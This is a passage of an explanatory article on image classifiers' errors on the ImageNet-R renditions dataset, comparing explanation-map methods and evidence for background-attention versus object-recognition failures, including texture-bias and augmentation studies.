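# Explanation maps and classifier errors on ImageNet-R

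## ImageNet-R, explanation maps and two kinds of error

ImageNet-R is a public test set of 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other depictions of animals and everyday things. Researchers use it to measure how well image classifiers handle pictures that do not look like ordinary photographs. An image classifier gives a picture one score for each class on a fixed list and predicts the class with the highest score. Classifiers trained on photographs make many errors on ImageNet-R. One way to investigate those errors is to compute an explanation map, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which is an image-sized array of scores for how much each region contributed to the classifier's output. People usually view the map as a heatmap on top of the picture.

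A classifier might label a cartoon of a lighthouse at night "candle" for two different reasons. (The error is invented, but both names are ImageNet-R classes.) It may have relied on the wrong part of the picture, the dark background and yellow glow that also often appear in photographs of candles, in which case the tower may hardly have mattered. Or it may have relied on the tower, a white column with a bright top, and matched that shape to the wrong class. Cropping out the night sky might fix the first error but would do little for the second, which would require the classifier to have a better internal description of what a drawn lighthouse looks like.

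### Attention failure and recognition failure

An attention failure is an error that a model makes because its evidence came from the wrong region. A recognition failure is an error that it makes even though its evidence came from the object, meaning the pixels that belong to the labelled thing. The set of those pixels is the object mask. "Attention" has its everyday sense here and does not refer to the attention weights inside a transformer, a type of network.

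Both kinds of error occur on ordinary photographs. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, computed explanation maps for errors on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, and concluded that classifiers may use erroneous background cues, which is an attention failure. The other kind appears in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which studied mistakes by ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is the usual baseline in this field. The method alters a misclassified image until the network assigns it to the true class, and a person then checks what had to change. For young bald eagles, the key change was a white head, which the birds have not yet grown. A check on 50 further pictures from the internet gave error rates of 88% for such eagles, 74% for painted wooden spoons (which ResNet-50 may label "maraca") and 48%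 for closed-toe sandals (which it may label "running shoe"). These look like recognition failures, but finding a change that flips the label is weaker evidence than finding which parts of the original image the network relied on.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinction in *ImageNet-Hard*, where they ask why classifiers have improved over the past decade. They hypothesize that newer networks improved mostly by getting better at zooming in on the informative region, and less by describing that region more accurately.

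The line between the two kinds of error is not perfectly sharp. Half of the evidence for "candle" could come from the sky and half from the tower. A network with no useful description of drawn lighthouses may also rely on the sky because it finds no useful evidence in the tower. The definitions above classify errors by where the evidence came from, whatever the reason, so this still counts as an attention failure even though poor recognition caused it.

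### How researchers built the test set and score it

The "R" in ImageNet-R stands for renditions, which are depictions of an object other than ordinary photographs of it, such as a tattoo of a lion or a photograph of a plush lion. The parent dataset, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and its makers told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet therefore contains few renditions. Testing an ImageNet-trained network on them creates a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training and test images.

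Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, set out to collect what ImageNet had excluded. They searched mainly on the photo-sharing site Flickr, pairing class names with style words, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then picked out the pictures that showed a rendition of the class. Graduate students checked that each remaining picture had the right label and did not contain objects from several classes. The team also added line drawings from an earlier collection, after removing mirrored duplicates, all-black images and one class that the collection's makers had gathered incorrectly. Some ordinary photographs still got through, which matters for the recognition view and is discussed there.

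Hugging Face's dataset card, *ImageNet-R*, lists sixteen styles. Ten are kinds of picture or design: paintings, sketches, cartoons, tattoos, graffiti, patterns, graphics, video-game images, work from DeviantArt (an art-sharing site) and a catch-all "art". The other six are physical objects: toys, sculptures, origami, embroidery, and plastic and plush objects. A classifier has to name the object shown, whatever its style, so the correct answer is "lighthouse" whether the lighthouse is embroidered or folded from paper. Texture varies widely between styles while shape tends to stay similar, and Basart, who helped build the dataset, describes it as emphasising shape over texture.

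Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They excluded a few, such as "triceratops", because ImageNet already contained many renditions of them. Other classes have few renditions anywhere; radiators, for example, are much harder to find in paintings than strawberries. Some classes are so similar that annotators could not have labelled the renditions reliably, as with cartoons of Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Because similar classes were excluded, the remaining errors are egregious, which makes them easier to diagnose.

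A classifier with 1,000 outputs therefore takes a test with 200 possible answers. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how they reduced the outputs to 200. The natural way is to ignore the other 800 classes and take the highest score among the 200. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* lists the position of each ImageNet-R class in ImageNet's own order, which this method requires. Taesiri and colleagues evidently score over 200 classes too, because they put the chance level for 36 guesses at 18% (36 in 200), compared with 3.6% (36 in 1,000) for the full ImageNet.

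ResNet-50 classified 36.1% of ImageNet-R images correctly, against 92.1% of ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, a loss of 56 percentage points. (Hendrycks and colleagues report these results as error rates, 63.9% and 7.9%.) Comparing ImageNet-R with ResNet-50's better-known accuracy over all 1,000 classes, 76.1% in the same paper, gives a loss of only 40 points. That comparison is unfair because the 1,000-class test includes many classes that are hard to tell apart, such as terrier breeds, and so is harder to begin with.

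These figures are for an old network. In a 2023 comparison by Taesiri and colleagues, ResNet-50 reached 35.4% accuracy, while CLIP-ViT-L/14, an OpenAI model trained on internet-scale data, reached 87.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier found that pre-training a larger network on roughly a billion Instagram images cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. They noted that Instagram has many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that network. The wide gap occurs in networks trained on photographs with the renditions removed.

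### How to compute an explanation map

Every method below starts from one picture, one trained network and one chosen class $c$, called the target class. The score $y^c$ is the network's output for that class before the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The methods differ in how they trace $y^c$ back to regions of the picture.

**Input gradients.** The oldest of these maps, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), rests on a simple question: if one pixel changed very slightly, how much would the score change? For an input value $x_i$ the answer is a partial derivative, and the map records its size:

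$$G_i^c = \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so each pixel has three derivatives, of which commonly only the largest is kept.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which is not quite the same as how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose the lamp of the lighthouse alone pushes the "lighthouse" score to its ceiling. Dimming the lamp a little then changes almost nothing, so the gradient there is close to zero and the map leaves out the lamp, even though it determined the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls this problem saturation. The remedy it gives is path integration, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank or neutral image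 to the real one. A separate problem is that taking the absolute value of the gradient erases the difference between pixels that raise the score and pixels that lower it, as Abhishek and Kamath (2022) point out in *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*.

**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the inside of the network instead of its input. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 pass a picture through layers of small filters. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the picture its pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer the patterns are fairly abstract, on the order of object parts, and the grid still preserves their position. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer, and $A_{ij}^k$ its value in row $i$ and column $j$. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the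 average gradient of the class score over all $Z$ cells of the grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and replaces every negative result by zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Suppose the layer has two feature maps. One responds to upright columns and has weight 0.5 for "lighthouse"; the other responds to waves and has weight −0.2. In a cell on the tower, the two maps have the values 4 and 1, so the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. In a cell on the sea, they have the values 0 and 3, so the sum is −0.6, which the ReLU changes to 0. The explanation map therefore highlights the tower but not the sea. Selvaraju and colleagues include the ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence on the class. They found that without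 it, explanation maps sometimes spread beyond the object.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the map starts as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches smoothly to the size of the picture. Each cell covers about 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel input, so the map can separate tower from sky but cannot single out one pen stroke.

**Masking.** A third family leaves the inside of the network alone, hides parts of the picture and watches the score. The early version slides a grey square across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many regions at once and at random. Let $I$ be the picture, $M$ a random mask with the value 1 where the picture stays visible and 0 where it turns black, and $f(I \odot M)$ the network's score for the target class on the masked picture. The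 importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the average score over all masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[ f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1 \right]$$

Nobody can run every mask, so RISE draws $N$ of them and takes a weighted average:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} M_n(\lambda)\, f(I \odot M_n)}{N\, \mathbb{E}[M]}$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[M]$, the average visibility of a pixel, corrects for the masks in which the pixel was hidden. Hiding each pixel independently can make a network's score change erratically, and it allows an enormous number of possible masks. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it with smooth edges, and shift it by a random amount. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's value, setting aside the smoothing, as the mean prediction when that pixel is included.

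A pixel with no influence therefore scores the average over all masks, not zero, so only the differences within a RISE map carry information. The method works on any network because it uses only inputs and outputs, but each mask requires a full run of the network. A picture with black patches is also unlike anything the network learned from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* classes the resulting errors as off-manifold failures, which arise when a method relies on the network's behaviour far from realistic images.

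**Relevance in transformers.** Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and the network computes its final scores from that token. In every layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on each other token. These weights alone are not a reliable explanation map, because a token can receive high attention without being important for the final class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) stresses in its review of the field. Attention rollout, a popular refinement, multiplies the weights of all layers together. It is unsuitable here because the calculation does not depend on the class, so an image gets the same map for "candle" as for "lighthouse".

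Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring the class back in. They start at the output with a relevance of 1 for the target class and 0 for all others, then pass relevance backwards layer by layer. If a layer computes outputs $L_i$ from inputs $x_j$, each output shares its relevance $R_i$ among the inputs according to their part in producing it:

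$$R_j = \sum_i x_j \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j} \frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

The total relevance is supposed to stay constant from layer to layer, which is difficult in transformers. Their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, and the shares of relevance given to each can become very large. For example, if the two values are 1001 and −1000, which add up to 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 1001 and −1000. The multiplications inside attention can change the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares at both places to keep them bounded.

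They then combine relevance with gradients. A transformer consists of $B$ blocks, numbered here from the output backwards, and each block has several attention tables side by side, its heads. For block $b$, let $A^{(b)}$ be the attention weights, $\nabla A^{(b)}$ their gradient with respect to the target score and $R^{(b)}$ their relevance. The method multiplies gradient and relevance entry by entry, averages over the heads ($\mathbb{E}_h$), keeps the positive part, and adds the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the skip connection:

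$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \right)^{+} \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \cdot \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The class token's row of $C$ holds one number for each patch. These numbers are arranged in the order of the patches and enlarged to form the map, which is about as coarse as Grad-CAM's. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) later extended the approach to other transformer designs, including models that handle text and images together.

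The four families can produce different maps for the same image. Researchers rank the families using insertion and deletion tests and localisation scores. The tests reveal or remove pixels in the order of importance given by the map, while localisation scores measure how much of the map falls inside the object mask. How well these rankings hold up on renditions is discussed later.

### Which class to explain

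When the network classifies a picture correctly, the choice of target class is easy because the predicted class is also the true class. When it makes an error, the two classes differ, and either is a reasonable target. For the lighthouse misclassified as a candle, someone might map "candle" to learn why the network gave that label, or "lighthouse" to learn what evidence there was for the correct one.

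Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 found a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and the map for "sheep" highlights the white ones. Anyone who saw only the "sheep" map would conclude that the network had used the right animals and would not know why it found a cow. With both maps, the likely explanation is a recognition failure in which the network mistook the black sheep for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest this may have happened because black sheep were scarce in its training data.

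For the cartoon lighthouse, a "candle" map on the tower points to a recognition failure, and a "candle" map on the sky points to an attention failure. The "lighthouse" map is harder to use because it can fall on the tower in both cases. It shows where the evidence for "lighthouse" lay, not whether there was enough of it. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the dog's breed, about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also shows that a map can locate the true class even when the network has almost ruled that class out. Rescaling a heatmap to its own maximum hides how weak the evidence was.

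Some methods cannot separate the two questions. Rollout does not take the class as an input. Selvaraju and colleagues found that fine-grained gradient maps for different classes were nearly identical, and Chefer and colleagues report much the same for older relevance methods on transformers. One can also explain a difference between scores, such as $y^{\text{candle}} - y^{\text{lighthouse}}$, to examine why the network scored one label higher than the other. Grad-CAM can do this because its formula accepts any output with a gradient.

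ImageNet-R tests a network on only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network's top class overall may differ from the answer the test records. For example, a network might well score a cartoon highest for "comic book", which is an ImageNet class but not an ImageNet-R class, while the test records "candle" as its answer. A map for the top class out of 1,000 would then explain a prediction that the test didn't count.

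There are three conflicting views of the errors on ImageNet-R. According to the attention view, classifiers go wrong mostly because they use evidence from the wrong part of the picture, and directing them to the object would prevent many errors. According to the recognition view, classifiers mostly do use the object in renditions, but fail because a drawn, stuffed or sculpted version does not match what they learned from photographs. Sceptics hold that explanation maps cannot settle the dispute because they do not reliably distinguish attention failures from recognition failures.

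## The view that classifiers look in the wrong place

A classifier learns from photographs that each have one label, and the label doesn't show which part of the photograph it refers to. If shovels often appear in snow, the network can lower its training error by treating snow as evidence for "shovel". The attention view starts from this fact. If this view is right, explanation maps for misclassified images should often highlight the background, and removing the background should raise accuracy. Researchers have tested both predictions, but mostly on ordinary photographs.

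### ImageNet-A

The main evidence comes from ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 ImageNet classes. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50 networks. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or had more than 15% confidence in the correct class. Graduate students then picked clear pictures of a single class from what remained. This process reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 80. The team estimates that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

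After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the team described several recurring errors. Many involved things that often appear near an object. The networks associated wood with nails, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. The paper shows heatmaps beside some of the photographs, which Basart identifies as Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class, with red for regions that raised its score and blue for regions that lowered it. (The standard Grad-CAM formula sets negative values to zero, so these maps must come from a variant.)

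Other errors on the same list fit the attention view less well. Networks classified thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, and digital clocks as calculators. They seemed to rely too heavily on colour and texture in the dragonfly photographs. A network can make any of these errors while basing its prediction on the object itself. The team gave no counts, so its examples show that background errors occur but not how common they are.

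### A count of maps that miss the object

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) drew 100 of the 7,500 photographs at random. A ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, classified 6% of them correctly. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for the predicted labels and checked by eye whether the highlighted areas overlapped the object. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, there was no overlap at all.

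In one example, the network classified a stingray in unusual surroundings as "volcano" with a confidence of 0.878, compared with 0.03 for "stingray", and the "volcano" map highlighted the surroundings. In another, it classified a garter snake as "stone wall", and the map highlighted the stone ground next to the snake. It classified a lynx on a wooden bridge as "park bench" because of the bridge. In the last two cases, the predicted class roughly matched something in the picture other than the labelled animal. When Li and colleagues mapped the true class instead, the maps for the stingray and the snake highlighted the animal. That is weak evidence that the network had detected either animal, since a Grad-CAM map can mark the true class even when its score is negligible.

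The criterion of no overlap is demanding. A map that covered mostly background but touched the object's edge would not count towards the 70%, so the true share of attention failures could be higher. There are more reasons to be cautious in the other direction, or in both:

- The count covers about 94 errors. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 79%.
- It comes from one network and one map method. At the usual input size, the last layer of a ResNeXt-50 has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, and many objects in ImageNet-A are small, so a map can miss a small object simply because it is coarse.
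- A heatmap fades out gradually, and people may disagree about where it ends. Li and colleagues report no second rater and no comparison with object masks.

How ImageNet-A was built matters even more when applying the 70% figure to other datasets. A ResNet-50 is likely to classify a photograph correctly when the background points to the correct class, and the filter then removes that photograph. The remaining photographs disproportionately have unhelpful or misleading backgrounds. The 70% therefore describes errors in a set where the filter raised the share of attention failures. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no such filter in the ImageNet-R paper.

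### Removing the background

Besides using the maps, Li and colleagues had ten volunteers draw a rectangle around the object in each photograph. They then gave the networks only the contents of the rectangle, enlarged to the usual input size. They discarded 127 photographs that contained several classes or that the volunteers could not recognise even with the label.

| Network | Accuracy on whole photographs | Accuracy on hand-cropped objects |
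|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

EfficientNet-B7 is a much stronger convolutional network, and AdvProp is a training scheme that adds deliberately perturbed images. Every network improved by more than ten points without retraining, which is good evidence that background was causing errors. The zero for ResNet-50 is partly an artefact, because the filter used that network to choose the photographs. Basart trained another ResNet-50 from scratch and got 2.17%.

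Cropping also makes the object larger, which could improve accuracy by itself. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and fed each group to ResNet-50 at roughly the size the object had in the original input. Accuracy was then 16.94%, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained without the enlargement. That fraction probably understates the effect of the background, because some of the crops were only 14 pixels across and ResNet-50 could hardly have recognised them on any background.

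An automatic version of the experiment gave smaller gains. Li and colleagues trained object detectors, which propose boxes and classify what is inside them, and used the class of the most confident box as the answer. With a ResNet-50 inside the detector, accuracy rose from 3.91% to 10.23% at the same input resolution. With EfficientNet-B7 and AdvProp, it rose from 44.70% to 53.95%. These gains are harder to interpret than those from cropping, because most of the detectors also learned from human-drawn boxes.

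Cropping removed about 26% of the errors for the ResNeXt-50, the network in the map study, and between 18% and 31% across the networks in the table. If the background had been the whole problem in 70% of the errors, cropping should have corrected far more of them. Part of the gap may come from the crops, since a rectangle still contains some background and removes context that might have helped. Part may come from inaccurate maps. But based on these numbers, I think the most likely explanation is that in many of these photographs the network relied on the background and would not have recognised the object anyway.

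Li and colleagues found support for this in a stricter set, ImageNet-A-Plus. It contains 3,286 photographs whose objects ResNet-50 still misclassified after cropping. The photographs are reframed so that the object fills about as much of the picture as in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the set, while two trained volunteers scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. The remaining errors resembled those on ImageNet-A, but without the background cues. For example, an oddly posed red fox was classified as a flamingo.

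### Swapping the background

A pasted background gives a cleaner test, because the object stays the same while its surroundings change. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, combined such a test with a network that hides part of its own input. A first network looks at the picture $x$ and produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. The classifier, a small ResNet-18, then receives

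$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot N$$

where $N$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the picture. The two networks train together. One penalty pushes the mask to hide a large part of the picture, another keeps it smooth, and a third keeps the classifier's internal description of the masked picture close to that of the full one. On average the mask keeps about half the picture. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, it guarantees that the hidden details played no part in the classifier's final step, although the mask generator did see them.

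For the swap test, Formby and colleagues used existing object masks to cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, then pasted each onto one of ten scenes, such as a beach, a jungle or a city. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 57.23% of these composites correctly, compared with 70.22% of normal ImageNet photographs. The masked classifier got 59.97% of the composites right, even though it was slightly worse on normal photographs (68.02%). In one case, the ordinary network labelled a jay on a beach a "sea lion", while the masked one classified it correctly.

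On ImageNet-A the same method made almost no difference. The ordinary network scored 1.98% and the masked one 2.09%, a difference of about eight photographs in 7,500. This result weakens the attention view but does not refute it. The mask generator was not given the object's location, and it may have kept the wrong half of these cluttered photographs. Formby and colleagues did not measure how well the masks matched the objects in ImageNet-A.

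Backgrounds carry a lot of information about the label. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the background behind an object and ranked the backgrounds by how closely the class they came from resembled the object's class, measured from the weights of ten trained classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the most related backgrounds to the least related, and it fell for all 35 models. When they removed the object and filled the hole with plausible scenery, six representative models still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

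Bersch and colleagues also decoded a class from each patch in one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, few patches decoded to the object's class. These errors are hard to assign to either view, because the unfamiliar background may have prevented the network from recognising the object. In a second group, which the team calls "found but lost", many patches decoded to the correct class but the final prediction was wrong. The correct class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes replaced the top prediction with the second corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct predictions wrong, though the team chose and tested the rule on the same images. The "found but lost" errors are the best candidates for attention failures in which the network recognised the object but still misclassified the image.

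### Does this carry over to renditions?

A misleading background can only cause errors in pictures that have one. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) notes that line sketches concentrate on the contours that make an object recognisable and leave out unimportant signals. Many sketches, origami models and product-style pictures of toys have a blank or uniform background, which leaves little to distract a classifier.

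Other ImageNet-R styles include more background. Paintings and video-game images often show whole scenes, and images of graffiti also show lettering, other drawings and objects in front of the wall. The backgrounds of physical renditions vary too. A sculpture may stand in a park, and a plush lion may sit on a cluttered sofa. Hendrycks and colleagues list the styles but don't measure how much background each contains, and no published study appears to have done so.

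Bersch and colleagues placed objects cut out of photographs on black, white or noisy backgrounds, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points relative to the original photographs. ResNet-50 loses 56 points on ImageNet-R. If blank backgrounds reduce accuracy about as much for drawings as for cut-out photographs, they explain only a minor part of that loss. Even the least related backgrounds reduced accuracy by at most 19 points more than the most related ones. The comparison is rough because the classes and models differ. Backgrounds may also matter more when the object provides weak evidence, as may well be true of drawings.

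Results on ImageNet-9, a nine-class test set from *Noise or Signal* (2020) that separates and recombines objects and backgrounds, suggest an effect of similar size. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that a standard network trained with labels is 86.2% accurate when the new background comes from the same class and 78.9% accurate when it comes from a random picture.

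The same paper offers some direct support for the attention view on renditions. Its experiments removed or swapped backgrounds during self-supervised training, in which the networks learned without labels by comparing altered copies of pictures. These networks did better on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-9. They also gained 0.6 to 1.8 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so some of the improvement on renditions may reflect better features in general. The same treatment brought no meaningful gain on ImageNet for networks trained with labels, the kind that showed the 56-point loss. Zooming in on the object and fine-tuning a network on its own relevance maps test more directly whether a change of focus prevents errors on renditions.

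## The view that classifiers find the object and misrecognise it

According to the recognition view, most of ResNet-50's 56-point drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R comes from the rendered object, not its surroundings. If this is right, training on more varied textures and styles should raise accuracy on renditions, even if it doesn't improve accuracy on cluttered photographs.

### Texture bias

In this literature, a texture is a surface pattern, such as fur or bark, that looks statistically similar from one spot to the next. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) rely more on texture than on shape. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, such as close-ups of animal skin. They kept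 only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture come from different categories.

One of these images shows a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three classes. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of the 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

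Renditions remove or replace an object's usual texture. A line drawing of a lion has blank paper where the fur would be, while a plush or marble lion has the texture of its material, much as the elephant-cat has the wrong skin. Either change can lead a classifier to misrecognise the object.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on pictures with almost no texture. The networks did much worse than people on solid black silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on edge drawings. Edge drawings are close to what ImageNet-R contains, but the result does not isolate the effect of texture. As the team points out, networks tend to perform poorly after any large change in image statistics, and these networks had never trained on sketches.

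Networks learn texture partly because it is nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of an animal. The correct class was among its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. To make texture useless, the team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a top-five accuracy of 92.9% on the originals and 16.4% on the repainted versions. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted versions reached 79.0% on them, and its share of shape answers in the conflict test was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. The same architecture can therefore learn to use shape when texture doesn't help it classify the training pictures.

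### Is it really texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conflict test. They argue that the transferred textures still contained colour and pieces of shape, and that people answered by clicking on icons resembling silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. They also point out that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that answers "elephant" may therefore have relied on elephant skin outside the cat, which would be an attention failure rather than a recognition failure.

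Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths fine surface detail but mostly preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up parts such as eyes and wheels. ResNet-50 retained 80% of its original accuracy with texture suppressed and 83% with the 3-by-3 grid, but only 28% with the 6-by-6 grid. With the 6-by-6 grid, people retained 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe retained 62%, so the weakness comes largely from training.

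The 80% figure is probably too favourable, because the filter removed only about half of the texture by the team's measures, and a ResNet-50 had classified most of the photographs with high confidence. Still, the network's accuracy is 92.1% on photographs but only 36.1% on ImageNet-R images of the same classes, so it retains just 39%. Missing texture alone is unlikely to account for a loss that large.

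The recognition view does not depend on texture alone, however, because renditions also change local shape. A cartoon lion may have dots for eyes and a zigzag for a mane, and an origami lion has neither. If ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, as Burgert and colleagues conclude, these changes should greatly reduce its accuracy. Their result weakens the claim that texture is the main cause of the errors, but it is compatible with a broader claim that the object's local features no longer match what the network learned.

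### Two ways to train the same network

Data augmentation means altering training pictures so that a network learns from more varied examples. Hendrycks and colleagues designed one such method, DeepAugment, alongside ImageNet-R. It passes each photograph through a second network that normally reproduces or sharpens images, while randomly disturbing that network's weights and internal signals. This produces a recognisable picture with strange colours and textures. AugMix, an earlier method, combines simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing the number of colour levels.

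Hendrycks and colleagues reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 57.8% with DeepAugment, 58.9% with AugMix and 53.2% with both. Repainting training pictures in artistic styles gave 58.5%. Pre-training on about ten times as many labelled pictures hardly helped (62.8%), and neither did adding self-attention modules, which help a network relate distant parts of a picture (63.2%). The team took the benefit of diverse augmentation as support for the texture-bias hypothesis. That interpretation calls for caution because, in the same experiments, using a larger network helped about as much as artistic repainting. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, had an error of 58.7% without any of these augmentations.

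Taesiri and colleagues compared the combined method with another training method, MoEx with CutMix. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training picture onto another and blends their labels. MoEx does something similar inside the network, exchanging the mean and spread of internal features between two pictures. The comparison included ObjectNet, a dataset of photographs showing objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. All three networks in the table are ResNet-50s.

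| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 36.17% | 24.09% | 35.92% | 0.00% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.82% | 46.77% | 32.62% | 34.81% | 3.87% |
| MoEx with CutMix | 79.04% | 35.52% | 23.96% | 38.59% | 7.97% |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy by 10.6 points on ImageNet-R and by 8.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, but lowered it by about one point on ObjectNet. MoEx with CutMix raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.7 points and slightly lowered it on both rendition sets. These results suggest that the main causes of error differ between renditions and ObjectNet's pictures, because a method that reduced a weakness behind most errors on both should have helped on both. ObjectNet's pictures have natural textures, and Taesiri and colleagues name cluttered backgrounds as a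 major reason for errors there. They also conclude that networks need more robust features, as well as better zooming, to recognise renditions.

Other explanations also fit the table. MoEx with CutMix raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 2.9 points, about as much as on ObjectNet, so it may simply have produced a better classifier of photographs. These numbers are not evidence that the network focused better on the object. The one-point fall on ObjectNet is small and could be random variation, since the table has only one network for each recipe and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Random variation is a much less plausible explanation for a gain of 10.6 points.

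ImageNet-A also makes the results harder to interpret, because both recipes improved accuracy on it. Much of that gain is again an artefact of how the dataset was filtered. Its photographs were selected because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so almost any change to ResNet-50 will correct a few of those errors.

A more serious problem is that accuracy does not show which part of the picture the network relied on. Distorted photographs look more like drawings than ordinary photographs do. Training on them could teach a network to name a drawn lighthouse correctly when it already responded to the tower, or to respond to the tower when it had previously relied on the sky. A gain in accuracy also need not come from a switch to shape. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylised training pictures may have improved robustness without changing shape bias. The contrast is good evidence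 that style and texture matter far more for errors on ImageNet-R than on ObjectNet, but weaker evidence that the errors on ImageNet-R are recognition failures.

### Training CLIP without renditions

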